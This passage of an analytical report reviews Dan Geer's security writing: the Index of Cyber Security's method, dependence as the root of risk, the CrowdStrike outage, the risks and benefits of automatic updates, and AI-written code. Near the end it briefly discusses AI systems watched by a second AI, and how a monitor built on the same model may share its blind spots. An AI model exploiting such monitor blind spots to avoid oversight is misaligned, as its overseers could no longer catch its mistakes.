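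In April 2011, he and Mukul Pareek, a risk specialist in the financial industry, launched the Index of Cyber Security, a monthly survey of people who deal with security threats in their daily work. Index of Cyber Security's *Respondents* lists chief risk officers, CISOs and their direct reports, along with selected academics and vendors' chief scientists. The target was 300 respondents, which SC Media's *Indexing risk perception* reported as the actual number. A year after the launch, Nextgov's *Cybersecurity index aims to penetrate the fog of marketing hype* (2012) put the number at roughly 200.

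The Index of Cyber Security's *Survey* has 25 questions covering attackers, their weapons, the effects they want, their targets, the available defences and overall perceptions. Respondents report only how each risk has changed since the previous month. They do not need a common definition or scale, because two people who define "malware" differently can still say whether it has become worse.

Each answer has a fixed weight. This is Geer's example of a month's answers:

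| Answer | Weight | Answers | Weight × answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much better | −20% | 6 | −1.20 |
| Better | −7.5% | 58 | −4.35 |
| Unchanged | 0% | 614 | 0 |
| Worse | +7.5% | 150 | +11.25 |
| Much worse | +20% | 15 | +3.00 |
| Total | | 843 | +8.70 |

The month's score, *s*, is 8.70 divided by 843, or 1.03%. The new index is last month's index multiplied by e to the power *s*, so an index of 1,000 would rise to about 1,010. Geer's column gives a score of 1.0235%, which would be correct for 850 answers rather than 843. If the example came from a real month, 850 answers would mean that only 34 people completed the survey.

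The Index of Cyber Security's *Index Calculation* explains why the index uses an exponential. If monthly changes were applied as ordinary percentages, a 15% fall followed by a 15% rise would take the index from 100 to 85 and then to 97.75. The exponential makes equal and opposite monthly changes cancel out.

The index started at 1,000 in March 2011 and rose 26.4% in its first year, going up every month. After five years Geer reported that respondents thought risk was rising "almost inexorably". Counterparty risk, from outside firms with legitimate access to an organisation's data, ranked in the top three in 52 of 58 months, media and public perception in 40, and activist hackers in 30.

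Several risks moved almost together. Data theft had a correlation of 0.971 with phishing and 0.958 with criminals. Geer joked that there might be only one risk, that of criminals stealing data by trickery "so that you look stupid in the newspaper". He may have been reading too much into the figures, because if he correlated the running totals rather than the monthly changes, any two risks that kept rising would have correlated strongly.

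Geer and Pareek also asked a different extra question each month. In September 2012, respondents said they would not reinstall 35.5% of their security products if they were starting over. In January 2016, the figure was 51.9%. Geer did not know whether it had risen because better products had appeared or because the risks had become harder to deal with.

The Index of Cyber Security stood at 7,856 in March 2024, which was still its latest published value in November 2025. That level depends on weights that Geer and Pareek chose, so it does not mean that risk had grown nearly eightfold. An average monthly score of only 1.3% is enough to reach it in 13 years. With weights half as large, the same answers would have given about 2,800.

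The upward trend has a more serious problem. Geer argued that a measure can be wrong and still show the right trend, provided it is always wrong in the same way. That is true of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, but in a survey about change the errors add up. If the risk never changed but pessimistic respondents reported an average rise of 1% every month, the index would still climb from 1,000 to about 4,760 in 13 years. Comparisons between risks, or between one month and another, are safer because a steady bias affects both sides. The survey also lets security staff check whether people elsewhere are seeing the same things, which was one of Geer's main reasons for running it.

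### The columns and a test of cloud security

Geer published much of this work in columns for *IEEE Security & Privacy* and for USENIX's magazine, *;login:*, where his column was called "For Good Measure". In *Dan Geer Keynote on "Intelligence" and His Remarkable Body of Work*, Nussbaum (2015) compiled a guide to his writing because so much of it was in talks and technical journals instead of books. Geer also used the IEEE columns for questions that weren't about numbers, such as who should get the keys when a company that issues digital certificates goes bankrupt ("On Abandonment", 2013).

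In *Is the Cloud Less Secure than On-Prem?* (2019), Geer and Wade Baker asked whether security flaws were more common in the cloud, on computers rented from a provider, than on companies' own premises. They took up Deloitte's prediction that companies would reach a "tipping point" in complexity as more than a quarter of their computing work moved to the cloud. Their data came from the security-rating firm RiskRecon and covered 18,000 organisations, 5 million computers and 32 million security findings.

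DSHR's Blog's *interesting articles from usenix* (2019) quotes their result as "a statistically significant but very low positive correlation" between the share of an organisation's computers in the cloud and its rate of serious findings there. Statistical significance means little in a sample of 18,000 organisations, where a correlation of just 0.015 would pass the usual test while accounting for about 0.02% of the variation. One of their graphs suggested that keeping computers on premises was safer only for very small or very large organisations, and not by much. The data gave little support to the idea of a tipping point, but they could not show what would happen to a company that moved to the cloud, because companies that choose the cloud may differ in other ways.

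### Public service and honours

According to his Lawfare biography, Geer was president of USENIX in 2000 and has appeared before Congress five times, twice as lead witness. Thieme mentions that Geer testified to the House Science Committee on public policy and electronic commerce. In April 2007 Geer testified to the House subcommittee on emerging threats, cybersecurity, science and technology.

He has also advised security companies. SoS-VO lists him as working for Veracode, which tests software for flaws, from April 2007, and The Org lists him as an adviser to QOMPLX and Attestiv. Since 2013 he has been one of the experts who review papers for the National Security Agency's annual Science of Security award.

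The Lawfare biography lists three honours: the USENIX Lifetime Achievement Award in 2011, the Cybersecurity Hall of Fame in 2016 and the Information Systems Security Association (ISSA) Hall of Fame in 2019. RSA Conference also mentions the USENIX award, but this report relies on the biography for the two halls of fame, not on an announcement by either body.

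## From monoculture to dependence as the source of risk

During his years at In-Q-Tel, Geer turned his 2003 complaint about Windows into a general claim about risk. His argument had already widened by April 2010, when he published *Cybersecurity and National Policy* in the Harvard National Security Journal. TaoSecurity's *Cyber insecurity is the paramount national security risk* (2010) takes its title from a line in that article. In 2013, according to the bibliography *Dan Geer*, he published *Resolved: the internet is no place for critical infrastructure*, in which his target was the whole network rather than one company's product.

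He set out the general claim in *Cybersecurity as Realpolitik* (Geer, 2014), his keynote at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas on 6 August 2014. Most of the talk was policy proposals, but near the end he said that "the root cause of risk is dependence". He had noticed that his retirement-fund custodian, a government payments office and his employer's payroll service no longer accepted instructions by letter. Each had come to depend on the internet and given up a method that had worked for a century.

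*A Rubicon* (Geer, 2018), an essay for the Hoover Institution, extended the idea of monoculture to what Geer called singleton technologies. "If a company should not hold a monopoly, then neither should a technology," he wrote. A shared standard can be a singleton. The KRACK attack of 2017 exploited a flaw in the WPA2 standard for wireless networks, so buying from several manufacturers gave no protection. The Meltdown and Spectre flaws affected rival chipmakers because the companies had separately arrived at similar designs.

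### The argument, premise by premise

Geer's first premise is that risk comes from dependence. Nobody is at risk from the failure of something they do not rely on, even indirectly. This is nearly true by definition, but he also makes claims about how much risk dependence creates. In 2018 he wrote that total risk rises with total dependence, and in *It Is Time to Act* (Geer, 2024) he called the two proportional. He offers no way to measure either, and risk also depends on how often the thing relied on fails. A hospital that replaces its own badly run server with a well-run one elsewhere takes on a new dependence and may still be safer.

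Dependence is also transitive. If A relies on B and B relies on C, then A relies on C, perhaps without having heard of it. Geer calls this interdependence. It correlates risks, because many parties that seem unconnected may all rely on the same C. The risk to A also depends on the fallbacks along the chain. If C fails on 1% of days and B can manage without it nine times out of ten, C's failures stop A on only 0.1% of days.

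Geer's next premise is that software systems usually have some way of failing together, which their complexity makes hard to see. He argues that older manual methods seldom fail for the same reason at the same time.

Geer concludes that hidden dependencies produce rare, very large failures. Losses have a heavy tail, which means that extreme losses are rare but frequent enough to dominate the average, so a run of quiet years is a poor guide to future losses. Geer conflates the effect of sharing a dependency with the effect of not knowing about it. A shared dependency lets failures coincide whether or not anyone knows about it, but when it is unknown, nobody prepares for those failures.

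In his 2014 keynote, Geer added a feedback loop to the argument. People underestimate a dependence shared by a whole society because nobody can measure it, so they secure it only for the short run. Failures then become rarer, which people mistake for safety, and they depend on the system even more. *A Rubicon* illustrates this with airline pilots, whose manual skills fade as automation does more of the flying. Flying has still become much safer, so greater dependence can be beneficial on average even as rare emergencies become harder to handle.

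### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent Windows computers a faulty update to Falcon, its program for detecting attacks. CrowdStrike later said the update made Falcon look for a 21st input when it had only 20, so it read memory outside the permitted range. Falcon runs in the core of the operating system, where such an error stops the whole machine, and many computers crashed again whenever they restarted. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, hospitals postponed procedures, and banks and broadcasters lost systems. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand.

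Geer published *It Is Time to Act* a week later. He did not name CrowdStrike, and wrote that there was "nothing new to be said" about the outage because people had known for 20 years that it was coming.

His first two premises fit the case well. Most stranded passengers had probably never heard of CrowdStrike, but they depended on it through their airline. Fewer than 1% of Windows machines were enough to cause the disruption because many belonged to large organisations that others relied on. The 2003 report proposed a cap on operating systems, which would not have covered a security product. Geer's 2024 article comes closer to the case, warning that specialist suppliers create correlated risks that the big general suppliers cannot see.

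The premise about hidden links fits less well, since the airlines knew they had bought Falcon. They may not have realised how little control they had over it. Customers could choose to stay on an older version of the program, but that setting did not delay this kind of update.

The outage also does not fit Geer's division of failures. In *A Rubicon*, he wrote that redundancy stops cascades started by random faults but worsens those started by an intelligent opponent. CrowdStrike's error was an accident, yet spare machines running Falcon crashed along with the rest. Redundancy helps only if the copies do not share the flaw, whatever triggers it. Geer got this right in 2014, when he quoted a passage on design faults that make redundant copies of a program fail under identical conditions.

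### The case for updates and shared platforms

The outage strengthened Geer's case in *Auto-Update Considered Harmful* (2021). As he summarised it in his interview with The Cipher Brief, automatic updating helps attackers as well as vendors. The destructive NotPetya malware of 2017 arrived through an update to a Ukrainian accounting program, and Caudill (2021) gives the earlier example of Flame, which used Microsoft's Windows Update system. Geer reluctantly concluded that automatic updates are probably a bad idea for some organisations, especially obvious targets. He thought others should try each update on test machines first, and he received none of the hate mail he had expected for these views.

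The objection to waiting is that it leaves known flaws open. Tom's Hardware's *Backdoored Automatic Updates Amplify NotPetya's Destruction* points out that many people postpone manual updates, and that announcing a patch shows malware writers where to look. *Out of the Loop* (2014), a study of 37 Windows 7 users by Wash, Rader and colleagues, accepts that late updates put people at greater risk. It also found that users need to stay involved, because they do not want every update and forced restarts can harm them.

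Both sides could cite the SolarWinds attack of 2020, in which attackers hid malicious code in legitimate, signed updates to network-monitoring software. Massacci (2021), in *The Right to Stay Unpatched and the Need to Design for Failures*, observed that some older versions did not contain the main back door, so customers who had skipped the update escaped it. He added that new features often bring flaws. A flaw disclosed in the Apache Tomcat web server in 2014, for example, was absent from a 2011 version. Trent Jaeger, replying to Massacci, argued that updates also remove flaws that nobody has yet exploited, and that the attackers could have put their code into a major release instead. The two agreed that both applying and ignoring an update are risky.

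Geer's advice is more defensible than a general ban on automatic updates because it varies with the organisation. But an organisation that waits relies on others to install the update first, and if everybody waits a week, the fault appears a week later. Vendors can avoid this by releasing updates in stages. If CrowdStrike had sent its file to 1% of the affected machines and then paused, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

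Shared platforms have a similar advantage, since one vendor's fix can protect millions of people who never knew of the flaw. Geer is mistaken when he claims in *A Rubicon* that risk is transitive but benefit is not, because a bank's customers gain from a patch to the bank's software just as they lose from a flaw in it. His argument is stronger if the gains arrive gradually and the losses all at once, which is a reason to keep a way of managing without the platform.

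### No silent failure, and a way to carry on

Geer defines security as the absence of unmitigable surprise, that is, of unexpected events that have no workable remedy. Nussbaum quotes a 2015 talk in which Geer gave this definition as a reason for wanting to predict the future. Geer accepts that systems will fail, but not that they fail silently, because nobody can mitigate a failure that nobody notices. SolarWinds was a silent failure, while CrowdStrike's was obvious but many customers had no quick remedy ready.

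In the 2014 keynote, Geer cited findings that outsiders, not the victims, discover 70–80% of data breaches. He wanted a law requiring organisations to report serious security failures, as doctors must report certain diseases. For lesser incidents, he favoured voluntary reporting modelled on a US aviation scheme, in which 44 airlines then shared data on near misses.

He also wanted every operator of critical infrastructure to prove that it could work without the internet. In the Cipher Brief interview he suggested stress tests like those regulators gave banks after the 2008 financial crisis. A test might ask whether a major supplier could still operate if a third of all network bandwidth disappeared and half of all desktop computers needed reinstalling by hand. *A Rubicon* extends the idea of fallbacks to daily life and praises Massachusetts for requiring shops to take cash. Geer thought such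 methods were cheap to keep because society had already paid for them. That is true of the equipment, but keeping the skills requires continued spending on practice because, by his own account of pilots, people lose skills they do not practise.

His liability proposal, written with the programmer Poul-Henning Kamp, would limit a software maker's liability to a refund if the maker supplies the complete source code and a licence to disable any part of it. Any other maker would be liable for whatever damage its software causes in normal use. Makers would have up to five years to prepare.

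This would give makers a reason to prevent failures, but it works poorly for correlated ones. A company that disables millions of machines in a morning may be unable to pay for the damage, and so may its insurers. Geer told The Cipher Brief that the reinsurer Munich Re was prepared to abandon cyber insurance rather than cover cyber war, because the industry might not survive the losses.

### Fewer failures or faster repair

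Geer describes two routes to perfect reliability. One is to drive the mean time between failures (MTBF), the average running time before a system fails, to infinity. The other is to drive the mean time to repair (MTTR) to zero. The standard formula for availability, the share of time that a system is working, shows why either would do:

Availability = MTBF ÷ (MTBF + MTTR)

Take a system that runs for 1,000 hours between failures and needs 10 hours to repair:

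| | MTBF | MTTR | Availability | Failures a year | Hours lost a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As it stands | 1,000 hours | 10 hours | 99.0% | 8.7 | 87 |
| Ten times fewer failures | 10,000 hours | 10 hours | 99.9% | 0.9 | 8.8 |
| Ten times faster repair | 1,000 hours | 1 hour | 99.9% | 8.8 | 8.8 |

The two improvements give the same availability because only the ratio of the two times matters, but they are not equally good for every user. A hospital might cope more easily with nine one-hour failures than with one ten-hour failure, while a factory that takes half a day to restart would prefer the single long failure.

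Repair also takes longer when a cascade failure disables many machines at once. If a technician needs 15 minutes per machine, one broken computer is a small matter, but 20 technicians would need 125 hours to repair 10,000.

Geer has had some reservations about fast recovery. In 2018 he warned that instant repair would mean automatic repair that nobody could stop. The fastest way to repair millions of machines is an automatic update, which he distrusts. In the Cipher Brief interview, he said that anyone with automatic updates needs automatic rollback "at the very least". To help many of CrowdStrike's customers, rollback would have had to work on machines that could not start properly.

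Small computers built into other equipment are a harder case of the same problem. Without remote access, nobody can fix a flaw found later, but attackers will try to use any remote access the makers have. In 2014, Geer proposed that devices without remote access should stop working after a fixed time, and that devices with it should be able to refuse a command.

### Sparse or dense flaws

The choice between preventing failures and recovering from them depends partly on whether the flaws in software are sparse or dense, a question Geer took from Schneier. Fixing one flaw in a program that has six removes a sixth of them, but fixing one in a program that has 6,000 makes no detectable difference.

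Suppose an attacker knows one randomly chosen flaw in a program, and the program's maker finds and fixes three. If the program has six flaws, the maker has a 50% chance of removing the one the attacker knows. With 6,000 flaws, the chance is 0.05%, and the maker would have to fix 3,000 to get back to 50%. Whether fixing flaws is worthwhile depends on how many there are and how much it costs to find them. New code can also add flaws faster than anyone removes the old ones.

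In 2014 Geer believed that software flaws were scarce enough for the US government to buy them all. He proposed that it offer ten times any competing bid and publish what it bought, which would make other countries' stockpiles worthless. He admitted that programs written by machines might change his mind. By late 2024 he was treating the question of whether flaws are scarce as open, and he told The Cipher Brief that anyone who cannot answer it should plan for fast recovery.

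### Dependence on AI

Geer's main worry about AI is that people will come to depend on it before they can examine it. *A Rubicon* sets a strict rule that nobody should trust an algorithm derived from machine learning unless people can usefully examine, on demand, the reasons for its decisions. He wanted designers to build in this ability early, because it would be hard to go back once people relied on the algorithm.

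McGraw, Geer and Figueroa (2024), in *Why the Data Ocean Is Being Sectioned Off*, applied the same worry to data. They argued that source data now matters more than source code, because a large language model gets its behaviour from the text used to train it. Companies with good data were hoarding it, which they called "data feudalism". They put the cost of building such a model from scratch at around $100 million, which left most organisations to build on a few models whose training data they could not inspect. Careful software makers keep old code and tools so that they can recreate a past version and find the cause of a flaw, and McGraw and colleagues wanted the same for data.

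They also warned of recursive pollution, in which errors from models end up on the internet and later models learn from them. This would create a monoculture even across competing companies, because their models could learn the same errors.

In the Cipher Brief interview, Geer discussed the unpredictable outputs of generative AI, which has randomness built in, whereas ordinary software should give the same result every time for the same input. He feared that the argument about automatic updates might become irrelevant, because the software's behaviour would constantly change and nobody could see it. Randomness and change are separate problems, though. A tester learns little from one run of a random system, but can make the same request 1,000 times before and after an update and compare the failure rates.

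Geer wondered whether each AI would need a second one to watch it, and whether this would take half as much power again, twice as much or ten times as much, but he gave no estimate. His views on redundancy also suggest that a watcher built on the same model may overlook the same mistakes.

He was then working on an essay, due in early 2025, about source data replacing source code. This may be *Indeterminism*, a 2025 article listed in the bibliography.

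### AI that writes and checks code

In *AI and Secure Code Generation*, Aitel and Geer (2025) reported that AI was writing 25% of Google's new code at the end of 2024. Nobody knew whether that code had more, fewer, or different flaws than human code. They saw many obstacles to AI matching even an average person at reading code for bugs. One was that a model could consider only about a few long novels' worth of text at once. They also thought that deciding whether an attacker could exploit a flaw was "firmly beyond current AI capabilities".

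Their doubts about AI's ability to find flaws soon became outdated. By April 2026, an essay on Schneier on Security, *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, described AI systems as getting better at finding and patching flaws.

Aitel and Geer had foreseen that AI might make the sparse-or-dense question moot by removing whole classes of flaw. One way to do this is to prove mathematically that code has a certain property. Language models can help write such proofs, and a computer can check them. A proof of memory safety rules out errors like the one behind CrowdStrike's crash, at least for the code and inputs it covers, so nobody has to judge whether an attacker could exploit them. It would not have stopped the SolarWinds attackers, who put working code into a genuine update.

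Another of their predictions creates a problem for Geer's advice on updates. They expected AI to help attackers quickly work out what a patch had fixed, which would make every patch a public disclosure of the flaw. An organisation that spends a week testing an update would then give attackers a week to use that flaw.
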